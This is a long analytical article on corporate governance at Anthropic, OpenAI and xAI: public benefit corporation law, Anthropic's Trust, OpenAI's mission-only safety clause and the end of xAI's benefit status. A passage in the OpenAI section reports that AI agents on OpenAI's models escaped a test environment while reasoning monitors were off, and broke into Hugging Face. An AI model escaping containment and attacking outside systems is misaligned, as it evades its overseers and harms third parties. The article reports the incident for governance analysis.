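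The remaining classes mostly keep votes away from people who might use them for profit. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the prospectus in his newsletter thezvi, writes that Google and Amazon receive Class N stock. These shares give them no say in electing directors, though The Tech Portal values each company's stake at more than $100 billion. The shares regain their votes if sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. Mowshowitz also reports that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them.

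Class F will begin to expire when two or fewer co-founders or their successors remain. The transition will take about three years, according to the Los Angeles Times. Ordinary investors will then be able to win a vote on the directors whom the Trust doesn't elect. But the board will also divide into three groups of similar size, serving three-year terms, so investors will be able to replace only some of those directors at each annual meeting. Companies once used staggered boards to discourage hostile takeovers. Much of the founders' power will therefore pass to the Trust, for as long as it keeps its share.

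Anthropic has also planned for losing the Trust. If someone who doesn't share the company's mission acquired the Class T stock, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, KSL reports. Those provisions alone wouldn't protect the public much, because the new owner could choose directors who considered safety briefly and then voted for profit.

### What Anthropic tells investors

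In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities, even when this lowers the value of their shares in the near term, NDTV Profit reports. It also refers to decisions that may conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests", in a passage quoted by The Straits Times. By including long-term interests, Anthropic warns buyers that the board might accept a loss it never expects to recover.

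The prospectus also sets out the safe harbour and the board's freedom to decide against stockholders, so a buyer who later complains that the board put safety first will have trouble claiming not to have been warned. The Los Angeles Times counted 42 uses of the phrase "Company Purpose" in the prospectus.

None of this requires Anthropic to give up any profit. Companies list risks in a prospectus largely to avoid being sued by share buyers for failing to disclose them. A warning that the board may sacrifice profit makes it harder to sue directors for doing so, but it doesn't help anyone sue them for failing to.

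Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic is willing to give up for safety, because the company wanted to sound as normal as possible. That is plausible, since it was trying to sell $81 billion of stock. If he is right, the document may be a poor guide to what the founders would do under pressure, and the safety of the arrangement depends even more on who holds the votes.

### What the statute supplies and what Anthropic added

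Much of what makes Anthropic unusual has nothing to do with PBC law. The table sorts the main provisions by where they come from.

| Provision | Source |
|---|---|
| Directors must balance three sets of interests | PBC statute |
| Protection for informed, disinterested decisions | PBC statute |
| Minimum holding for stockholders who sue over the balance | PBC statute |
| A stated public purpose | PBC statute requires one; Anthropic chose the words |
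| A report on the public benefit | PBC statute requires one every two years; Anthropic promises one every year |
| Trust and Class T stock | Anthropic |
| Class F share and Founder LLC | Anthropic |
| Classes E and N | Anthropic |
| Staggered board after Class F ends | Anthropic |
| Safety and risk committee of the board | Anthropic |
| Freedom from Nasdaq's rule on nominating committees | Nasdaq; Anthropic chose to use it |

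An ordinary Delaware company could issue special shares to a trust, keep control with its founders or stagger its board. But the Trust works better at a PBC, because PBC status lets the directors the Trust elects put the public ahead of profit. The Trust can replace at least some directors who never do so.

The Class F share protects the founders from outside investors, and it would protect them equally well if the founders decided to pursue profit at the public's expense. Of everything Anthropic has added, only the Trust gives someone with no financial stake in the company a check on the founders.

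### Is the Trust strong enough?

The experts who spoke to the Associated Press doubted that the structure would constrain Anthropic much, because the company has so much room to decide what counts as a benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell said in the report on Boston 25 News that people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" sincerely believe their work is good for humanity and may not think to ask the right questions about it. Trustees from outside the industry could help, but they choose their own successors and must hear the company's views first.

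Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley said the Trust's power is limited because the trustees can't make everyday decisions or manage the company. If they disagree with the directors, he said, they have to remove them, and "they may not be able to remove a majority."

The trustees also cannot fire the chief executive, as an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The article appeared two weeks after OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back. Anthropic's trustees would have to replace directors and hope the new ones fired the chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it designed the Trust, told TheWrap that stability was a central aim. She still thought a crisis like OpenAI's could happen at Anthropic. If she is right, the Trust has some real power, even if using it would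 be slow and messy.

Another objection is that the trustees may not know enough about AI safety. Mowshowitz describes the Trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, comes from global health, and the other trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. They are well placed to notice a conflict of interest or a careless board, but they may find it harder to judge whether an odd result in a safety test should stop a release. They can ask the company for resources to get advice.

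The people who designed the Trust would say that some of these complaints are based on a misunderstanding of its purpose. Morley and colleagues write that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales, so they wanted a structure that investors could accept. They have an obvious interest in defending it, but they also call it a "modest experiment" and explain how the company can amend it. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change it without the trustees' consent. This reassures investors but worries people who want the Trust to restrain them. In Anthropic's view, safety and commercial success seldom conflict in daily business. The Trust exists for the extreme events when they do, so the plan calls for trustees with no power over ordinary decisions.

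This is a good answer for most of what the company does, such as pricing or hiring, but it is less convincing for new models. One of Anthropic's examples of the Trust's work is making sure leaders check future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first. But an AI company releases models as a normal part of its business, and a dangerous one may look routine until it is released. The trustees would have to recognise the danger beforehand, from information the company gives them, and then persuade directors they may not be able to replace.

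Gadinis thinks publicity could be as effective as any of these mechanisms, because a listed company has to answer questions from investors and regulators. If the trustees lose an argument with the founders over a release, they can also make that public in their comments at the end of the next annual report.

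## What does OpenAI's charter commit it to?

OpenAI's charter forbids its directors to consider stockholders' financial interests on safety and security questions, though Delaware's statute would allow it. OpenAI's first plan for a PBC had no such rule, and the company accepted it in October 2025 after long negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Those two officials can do more to enforce the rule than anyone else outside the company, but OpenAI hasn't said publicly which decisions it thinks the rule covers.

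### The company that the PBC replaced

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, expecting donations to pay for its research. Computing soon cost more than donors would give. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), GPT-3 (2020) took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1 (2018). To raise more money, the nonprofit created a for-profit company beneath it in 2019 that could sell stakes to investors. Investors and employees could earn only capped returns, and any profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

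The company's operating agreement was a contract that bound every investor. Under it, the company's duty to the mission and to the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit." Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign against the restructuring, quoted that passage in a letter to the two attorneys general. The signers included a former OpenAI employee and Michael Dorff of UCLA's law school.

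The nonprofit also managed the company through a wholly owned subsidiary. Attorneys general supervise charities, so this arrangement let officials in Delaware, the nonprofit's legal home, and California, where it held its assets, question its directors about almost anything the company did.

### The argument over a default PBC

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. A PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would pay for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

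Not For Private Gain replied that control would not be enough. By default, PBC directors must balance all three sets of interests, no matter who elected them. If the nonprofit fired a board for choosing profit over safety, the new directors would face the same facts under the same duty and might think they had to make the same choice. The nonprofit could keep replacing directors, but it could no longer manage the company itself. State officials would also lose influence, because they supervise the nonprofit and can reach the company only through it. The letter asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI state in the PBC's charter that the mission takes priority.

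The letter overstates what the balancing duty requires. The statute doesn't rank the three interests, so the new directors could lawfully choose safety. But nothing would have required them to, whereas the old operating agreement put the mission first.

OpenAI's case for the change was mostly about money. It told California that many investors had declined to join its recent funding rounds because it couldn't offer them ordinary shares. Those who did invest put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that it would turn into debt unless OpenAI restructured, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025, and Google $75 billion. OpenAI argued that if it couldn't keep up, companies with no charitable mission might end up with AGI.

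In a letter to staff that OpenAI (2025) published, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the profit caps had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies." He also called the PBC the standard form at rivals such as xAI, although xAI had dropped that status a year earlier.

These arguments explain why investors wanted ordinary shares with no cap on returns, but not why the mission had to lose its priority. Investors in the old company had already accepted that the mission came first. OpenAI could have sold ordinary shares in a PBC whose charter put the mission first on every question, though investors might have paid less for them.

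### The terms of October 2025

The California Department of Justice (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit on 27 October 2025. Delaware issued its own statement the next day, when OpenAI filed the new charter. The main terms, which also appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), are these:

- OpenAI Group's stated purpose is the nonprofit's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.
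- Its directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues.
- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them.
- The Foundation keeps a Safety and Security Committee that can halt the release of a model.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, serve only on the Foundation's board.
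- The attorneys general get notice of major changes. In California, the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker rights for itself.

Under the second term, the mission-only clause, directors must "consider only the Mission" when they deal with safety and security, and they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest."

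OpenAI moved towards that wording in stages. In May 2025 it told California that directors would balance the statute's three interests. It later promised, before the deal, that safety decisions would "always be guided by this mission", which would still have let directors weigh profit. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, made the stricter rule a condition of not objecting to the restructuring.

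The Foundation has strong but incomplete control of the board. Stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but those other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warned that investors could use this power against directors who cared too much about the mission. The power would be hard to use, given how the stock was divided when the deal closed. The Foundation held 26 percent, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors 47 percent. If every share carries one vote, removing a director whom the Foundation supports would take about 90 percent of the stock that the Foundation doesn't own, including Microsoft's.

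The Foundation could sell its 26 percent stake and still choose the board, because its power comes from a special class of stock (Bracy 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*).

Not For Private Gain's statement compares the result with the old structure and the December 2024 plan. The table gives its main points.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | Result in October 2025 |
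|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Always | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the company | None beyond a minority stockholder's | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| State oversight | All the company's decisions, through the nonprofit | Almost none | The nonprofit's remaining powers and 20 commitments |
| Who governs AGI once it exists? | The nonprofit | Not mentioned | The company, subject to the nonprofit's remaining powers |
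| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2 percent, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

The group called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, but still contrary to the charitable mission. It regretted most that the nonprofit would no longer govern AGI. It welcomed the company's adoption of the OpenAI Charter as its working principles, because the Charter includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. But that promise isn't in the company's corporate charter, so the group concluded that it doesn't legally bind OpenAI Group.

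### A profitable model under the mission-only clause

OpenAI Group might have a model like the ones at Alder and Birch, with $4 billion of expected revenue and a 5 percent chance of a serious attack on hospitals. Minutes showing that the directors had weighed investors' returns against that danger would help them in court under the default duty, but would be evidence of a breach under OpenAI's charter.

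The clause doesn't determine how directors vote, because directors who consider only the mission could still disagree. The mission is for AGI to benefit all of humanity, so one director could support the release because doctors would use the model to find new drugs, while another could oppose it because of the hospitals.

OpenAI's directors can also justify pursuing profit as a means to the mission. According to the OpenAI Charter, OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any effect on how AGI changes society. A director could therefore argue that the $4 billion would pay for safety research and keep OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals. OpenAI defended its whole restructuring in much the same way. An ordinary Delaware board may serve the public only as a means to profit, and OpenAI's board faces the reverse restriction on safety questions. In practice, directors at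 either kind of company can often justify a decision made for the forbidden reason by citing the permitted one.

The clause does bar directors from arguing that a model is dangerous but should be released because investors need the revenue before the company lists its shares. A director who wants to delay the model can cite the charter and refuse to discuss the share price. The default duty is weaker because it would let the board hear her objections and still put revenue first.

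The Foundation's own wealth makes this harder. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, it has a financial stake in the company it oversees, worth close to $200 billion by September 2026. A 10 percent fall in the share price would cost it nearly $20 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases. It also has a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The clause seems to forbid directors from counting these losses and gains, because the Foundation is a stockholder like any other. But directors will still know about them, and Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant could bias decisions towards speed.

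An investor might also challenge the clause itself, because it forbids directors to consider interests that section 365(a) requires them to balance, and a Delaware charter can't contradict state law. The memorandum refers to section 141(a), a part of ordinary corporation law that lets a charter change how the board manages the company. That is probably enough to defend the clause, since Delaware gives drafters wide freedom and its attorney general insisted on the clause, but a judge could disagree.

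### The dispute over "safely"

The mission's wording matters because directors may consider only the mission on these questions. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, noticed that the nonprofit had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the filings. Those for 2022 and 2023 described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." In the filing for 2024, which came out in November 2025, the stated mission is only to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

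Ebrahim took the change as a sign that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of safety. He thought it would be hard to hold either board accountable for safety when neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's mentions it. OpenAI said the new words served the same goal, and that it planned to reach it mainly by trying to build safe AGI.

OpenAI is right that the nonprofit's legal purpose didn't change. A tax filing describes a charity's mission but doesn't set it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (April 2025) quotes the purpose from the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, which already used the shorter wording.

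Ebrahim has a stronger case about the company. Its old operating agreement described the mission as ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity." The PBC's stated purpose leaves out "safe", so a director who wants to release a risky model could now argue that the mission is to benefit humanity and doesn't mention safety. A colleague could reply that a catastrophe wouldn't benefit all of humanity, and for the worst dangers that reply is enough. For smaller ones, such as a few hospital shutdowns weighed against a million faster diagnoses, the colleague would have a stronger argument if the word "safe" had been kept.

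The phrase about financial return disappeared from the tax filing at the same time. The new description is accurate on this point. On matters other than safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may weigh investors' returns just as directors of any other PBC may.

### What counts as a safety issue?

Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's summary defines "safety and security issues". The term surely covers releasing a model that can break into computer networks and deciding how to test it. It is less clear whether it covers moving computing power from safety research to a new product, or lobbying against a safety law. Not For Private Gain criticised the clause for not expressly covering lobbying. If the directors can treat a decision as purely commercial, the default balancing duty and its safe harbour apply, so how they classify a decision can matter as much as how they vote on it.

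The memorandum partly answers the question. The clause covers every action and decision of the Safety and Security Committee, so an assertive committee could probably widen the clause's scope by taking up more subjects. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee can demand changes to a model or stop its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

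That contract and a September 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board set out the committee's powers in more detail. OpenAI has published neither document, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), so the public can't check what the committee may veto. Under the memorandum, California's attorney general must receive the contract, which lets him check.

Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings and receives the papers sent to its directors. When the deal closed, every other Foundation director also sat on the company's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". But if the company's directors ignored the mission, the Foundation's board, which has the power to fire them,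 would consist mostly of those same directors.

On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, formerly one of Anthropic's trustees, to its own board but not the company's. That met the requirement for a second separate director about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website that grades the company on the agreement, called the appointment the bare minimum because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still served on both boards. The two separate directors can't outvote the other nine, but they can ask questions that the others might prefer to avoid. Kolter's committee also has its own veto.

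### The first year

The best public evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He also said the company hadn't resisted. OpenAI hasn't said which models these were or what worried the committee, so it's hard to tell how much the company gave up by delaying them.

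In a September 2026 report written before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain checked 20 commitments against public information. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three "potentially noncompliant": the mission-only clause, the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and the requirement that most directors be independent. The other four were unclear, partly met or not yet due.

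The group's doubts about the clause come mainly from the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the cyber tests three days later. Its systems for monitoring the models' reasoning weren't running on these tests.

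This is good evidence of carelessness but weak evidence that anyone broke the mission-only clause, which restricts what directors may consider when they make a decision. The report doesn't show that the directors knew about the warnings in June, let alone weighed them against profit. The incident suggests that a rule about directors' motives does little if employees make the dangerous decisions and the board never hears of them.

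More staff for the committee might help with that. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC "ensures safety". That fits badly with an agreement that gives a committee of the nonprofit the final say on safety. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident.

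### Who could act on a breach?

As with the default duty, an injured hospital couldn't sue to enforce the clause, and most stockholders would have no financial reason to. The Foundation could sue as a stockholder or, more simply, replace the company's directors. Either step would require the Foundation's own directors to act against a board on which nearly all of them sit.

That leaves the attorneys general, who can take the Foundation's directors to court for failing in their duty to the mission, for instance by keeping company directors who put profit ahead of safety or by approving a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Jennings's office notes that the Foundation's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", and the beneficiaries of a Delaware charity usually rely on the attorney general to represent them.

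California can also enforce the memorandum in a San Francisco court, and neither side can end it alone. But while OpenAI promised in the memorandum that the charter would contain the mission-only clause, it didn't separately promise that the company's directors would obey it. If they broke the clause, California might have to argue that the Foundation's directors had failed to supervise them.

Even so, this is much stronger than the default duty, which only investors can enforce. Unlike investors, state officials don't lose money when OpenAI delays a model. They also have lawyers, regular meetings with the company's senior staff, and the right to be told about major changes in advance. None of this comes from PBC status. The clause relies on a section of Delaware law that also applies to ordinary companies, and the officials have power over OpenAI because a charity controls it. Under the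 December 2024 plan, OpenAI would have been a PBC with almost none of this oversight.

The officials also have economic interests to consider. The memorandum begins with several paragraphs about the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to California, and it includes the company's promise to keep its headquarters there. Venture capital for AI has since helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, and half of that investment is linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A governor or attorney general who drove OpenAI away would face political consequences.

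When OpenAI restructured, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized", in the words of the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). He still sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, which he blamed on a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from its risky practices. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. He also pointed to the company's new safeguards and published reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

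The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. California could use both against a company with no public purpose in its charter, without having to prove that any director had been thinking about stockholders' financial interests.

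## What did xAI promise, and how did it end the status?

xAI's charter promised that the company would have a positive effect on society and the environment. The promise lasted about a year. xAI deleted it in May 2024 without an announcement, and for the next fifteen months rivals, reporters and even its own lawyers went on describing the company as a benefit corporation.

### A purpose copied from the statute

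Elon Musk had tried to use the form before. In 2017 he and his co-founders at OpenAI, which was then purely a nonprofit, discussed starting a for-profit company that could raise more money. OpenAI (2025) alleges in its April counterclaims against him that he demanded a majority of the shares and control of the board. He also had his wealth manager register a Delaware PBC called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies. The co-founders refused. This is his opponent's account, but it is consistent with the law, which doesn't limit how many votes one person may hold in a PBC, so a founder can adopt a public purpose and keep complete control.

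Musk formed X.AI Corp. in Nevada on 9 March 2023. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* describes the company as a PBC from the start, but the Future of Life Institute says it began as an ordinary for-profit company and amended its charter in April to become a benefit corporation. The Nevada Secretary of State's *Filing History* (2023) supports the institute's account. A copy printed on the evening of 14 April lists the original charter and one routine form but no amendment. If the institute and the filing history are both right, xAI became a benefit corporation in the second half of April.

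The public learned of it much later. In *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal*, Peterson cited a Nevada filing from late November 2023. That filing may have repeated wording already in the charter. If it didn't, xAI held the status for only about five months.

xAI's stated purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole." Nevada's statute uses the same words to define the "general public benefit" that every benefit corporation in the state must pursue, so xAI promised only what the law already required. The clause doesn't mention AI, safety or humanity.

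Nevada also lets a company add a specific public benefit, such as improving human health or advancing knowledge, and declare that it intends to give that benefit priority. Without such a declaration, the directors don't have to put any interest above the others. Musk could have added a benefit about preventing AI disasters, as Anthropic's founders wrote "responsibly" into their company's purpose and OpenAI later wrote its mission into its purpose.

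### What Nevada's law required

The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* (2013) requires directors to consider how their decisions affect shareholders, workers, the customers who are supposed to benefit, the community and society, and the environment. They must also consider the company's short-term and long-term interests and its ability to achieve its public purpose.

Directors who must consider an interest don't have to act on it. Suppose a benefit corporation wants to run a data centre on gas turbines because a grid connection would take two years. Its directors must consider the neighbours' air and the climate, but they may then approve the turbines. The law presumes that they acted in good faith and on an informed basis unless someone proves otherwise. The decision would probably survive a lawsuit in Delaware too, because of the state's safe harbour.

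Nevada's reporting rules are stricter than Delaware's. A benefit corporation must send its shareholders a report every year and post it on its website, though it may omit directors' pay and confidential information. The report must explain how the company pursued its public benefit, how far it succeeded and what got in the way. The board must also state whether, in its opinion, the company failed in any material respect to pursue its purpose, and if so, how.

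The report must assess the company's social and environmental performance against a third-party standard. An outside body must write the standard, but the company can apply it to itself, and the chapter expressly excuses the company from having anyone audit or certify the result. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* wrongly states that Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess it each year.

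The checklist does have to be fairly good. The body that writes it can't have a material financial relationship with the company, and no more than a third of that body's governing board can come from the industries it measures. It must also invite public comment and disclose its criteria and their weights. An AI company therefore couldn't assess itself just by counting its own research papers, as it probably could in Delaware. But these standards cover overall social and environmental performance, so a company could comply with the chapter and still say little about whether a new model might help someone attack a power grid.

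Nevada also lets more people sue than Delaware does. A single director can sue on the company's behalf, and so can a shareholder with 2 percent of any one class or series of stock. The charter or bylaws can give the same right to anyone else, but members of the public don't have it otherwise. xAI could have given it to a safety charity or a university, which could then have sued without owning a share.

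A plaintiff who won would get little money. Under the chapter, neither the company nor its directors owe damages for failing to create a public benefit. A judge could still order the company to act, for example by publishing a missing report. If the company broke the rules without justification, the judge could also make it pay the plaintiff's reasonable legal costs, which would help an investor who cares about the public but doesn't want to pay for a lawsuit.

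| | Nevada benefit corporation | Delaware PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | General benefit to society and the environment; a specific benefit is optional | At least one specific public benefit |
| Directors' duty | Consider a list of interests | Balance three sets of interests |
| Report to shareholders | Every year | At least every two years |
| Outside standard | Compulsory, but the company applies it | Only if the charter or bylaws require it |
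| Publication | Compulsory, on the company's website | Only if the charter or bylaws require it |
| Who may sue | The company, any director, holders of 2 percent of a class or series, owners of 5 percent of a parent company, and anyone the charter or bylaws name | Stockholders with 2 percent of the shares, or $2 million worth at a listed company if that is less |
| Vote to end the status | Two-thirds of every class and series | A simple majority, unless the charter requires more |

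On paper xAI had chosen the stricter of the two laws, at least on reporting, enforcement and exit.

### The missing report

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an advocacy group, uncovered the filings that ended xAI's public benefit corporation status. According to a Dailymotion summary of CNBC's story, experts noted that xAI never published the impact reports that people expect from such a company.

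xAI may have owed only one. A Nevada benefit corporation has 120 days after its financial year ends to send out its report, or it can wait and send it with any other annual report to shareholders. If xAI's financial year matched the calendar year, the 120 days for its 2023 report ran out on 29 April 2024. By 9 May the company was no longer a benefit corporation.

The dates are consistent with xAI having given up its benefit corporation status to avoid the report, but also with it having forgotten the report. xAI may have used a different financial year, or planned to send the report later with other papers. It could also have sent shareholders a private copy, although the chapter required it to post the report on its website too.

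xAI released its chatbot, Grok, on Musk's social network X in November 2023. The report would have been useful because the board would have had to explain in public what good the company had done that year and by whose standard. Under the chapter, a director or a large enough shareholder could have sued if the company failed to deliver or post the report. The chapter doesn't specify whether anyone can still sue after the company has given up the status.

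### How xAI left

A Nevada company ends its benefit corporation status by deleting the sentence in its charter that declares it. At least two-thirds of the votes in every class and series of stock must approve the change, and shares that normally can't vote get a vote on it. A charter can raise that threshold but can't lower it.

This lets small groups of investors block the change. Suppose a founder owns 95 percent of a company and outside investors hold the other 5 percent as a separate class. Investors with slightly more than a third of that class, or about 1.7 percent of the whole company, can stop the founder. At a Delaware PBC with the usual voting rules, the founder could make the change alone.

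If a Nevada company becomes a benefit corporation, a shareholder who objects can make it buy back their shares at market value. The state's chapter on benefit corporations offers no such buyout when a company gives up the status, so someone who invested because of the public purpose would have to keep their shares or find their own buyer.

Nevada records show that xAI ended the status. It probably filed the amendment in the first nine days of May 2024, since the Future of Life Institute dates it to that month and the status was gone by the 9th. Nobody has published the result of the vote or a list of who held which shares. If xAI followed the law, two-thirds of every class of shares approved the amendment, including any class held by outside investors. There is no evidence that xAI skipped the vote, but if it did, the amendment had no effect and xAI remained a benefit corporation.

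xAI hasn't explained its reasons, and it didn't answer reporters' questions. It was raising money that month, and some investors may have wanted a board with an ordinary duty to them. Investors can't have required this as a general rule, because Anthropic has raised far larger sums as a PBC. Musk was also still pursuing his first lawsuit against OpenAI, filed early that year, which accused it of abandoning its public mission. That would normally have given him a reason to keep xAI's public purpose, or at least to drop it quietly.

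Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology accused xAI of using the status for publicity and then abandoning it. There is little evidence for the publicity claim. The public seems to have learned of the status from Peterson, who read about it in a state filing, so xAI probably wasn't using it to seek attention. The accusation fits the following year better, when xAI's lawyers were still citing the status after the company had given it up.

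### The wrong label in court

Musk sued OpenAI again on 5 August 2024, this time in federal court. He added xAI as a plaintiff on 14 November, six months after it stopped being a benefit corporation. xAI nevertheless described itself to the court as a "Nevada benefit corporation", and it was still claiming the status in May 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Musk's lawyers used xAI's public benefit status to support their case against OpenAI. In their motion for a preliminary injunction, an order that would restrain OpenAI until the trial, they wrote that Musk had started xAI, "a public benefit corporation", to carry out his commitments to open-source AI. They also asked the judge to stop OpenAI's nonprofit from converting into a for-profit enterprise. xAI was criticising OpenAI for giving up a public mission, but it had deleted its own a few months earlier.

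OpenAI's nonprofit was a charity that donors had given money to for a public purpose, while xAI was always a for-profit company whose investors could expect returns with or without public benefit status. Dropping the status took nothing from a charity, but it made xAI a poor example of the principle its lawyers were defending.

The mistake doesn't appear to have affected the ruling. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) repeats the label in its summary of the plaintiffs' case. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected xAI's claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had organised an investors' boycott, because xAI hadn't produced enough evidence of one, and noted that xAI didn't dispute having raised more than $11 billion. Neither point depended on whether xAI was a benefit corporation.

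Musk's lawyers probably didn't know that xAI had ended the status, though they could have been deceiving the court. OpenAI's lawyers, who had every reason to embarrass Musk, also called xAI a Nevada public benefit corporation in their counterclaims of 9 April 2025. On 5 May Fortune (2025) listed xAI alongside Anthropic as an AI company with the status, and Sam Altman made the same mistake in his letter to OpenAI's staff. Any of them could have looked up the company's filing history on Nevada's business website.

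Litigators often work from old descriptions of their clients, so their ignorance doesn't prove that xAI's managers had also forgotten the status. But it does show how little outsiders relied on it, since a customer, regulator or investor who depended on xAI's public purpose would probably have noticed within fifteen months that it was gone.

xAI merged with X in March 2025 and didn't restore the status. CNBC finally reported the change on 25 August 2025.

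### What came out at the trial

When Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in the spring of 2026, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, asked him whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Musk said it "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had that risk too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. He added that he didn't object to for-profit AI companies in general, only to turning a nonprofit into one.

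The next day, 30 April, Musk confirmed that xAI was a for-profit business and that it hadn't released its newest models as open source, according to Piedmont Exedra. That seems inconsistent with his lawyers' earlier claim that he had started the company to further open-source AI. Savitt asked why, if having a nonprofit to build advanced AI mattered so much, he had never founded another. Musk replied that he had already created OpenAI and asked, "Why would I create another one?"

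Piedmont Exedra's account of the cross-examination doesn't mention that xAI had once been a benefit corporation, although the change had been public for eight months. Savitt could have made good use of a question about it, but the status wouldn't have changed any of Musk's answers about profit, since a benefit corporation is a for-profit company. The judge told the lawyers that the trial concerned breach of charitable trust, not the safety of AI, and barred testimony about human extinction. When one of Musk's lawyers insisted that the risk was real, she remarked that his client was building the same technology.

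### Into SpaceX

By then xAI belonged to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had merged in February 2026 with XAI Holdings, the owner of both the AI business and X. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes xAI as having billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, and as under scrutiny from regulators because its chatbot had spread sexualised images. In May Musk announced that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and that its products would carry the name SpaceXAI. Mint's *Elon Musk is dissolving his AI company. What that means* calls this a restructuring before SpaceX's initial public offering, which followed in June.

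The *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) describes xAI's parent, SpaceX, on its cover as "a Texas corporation." Texas also offers public benefit status, but the cover doesn't claim it. People who buy SpaceX shares to invest in Grok are therefore investing in a company that presents itself as an ordinary corporation.

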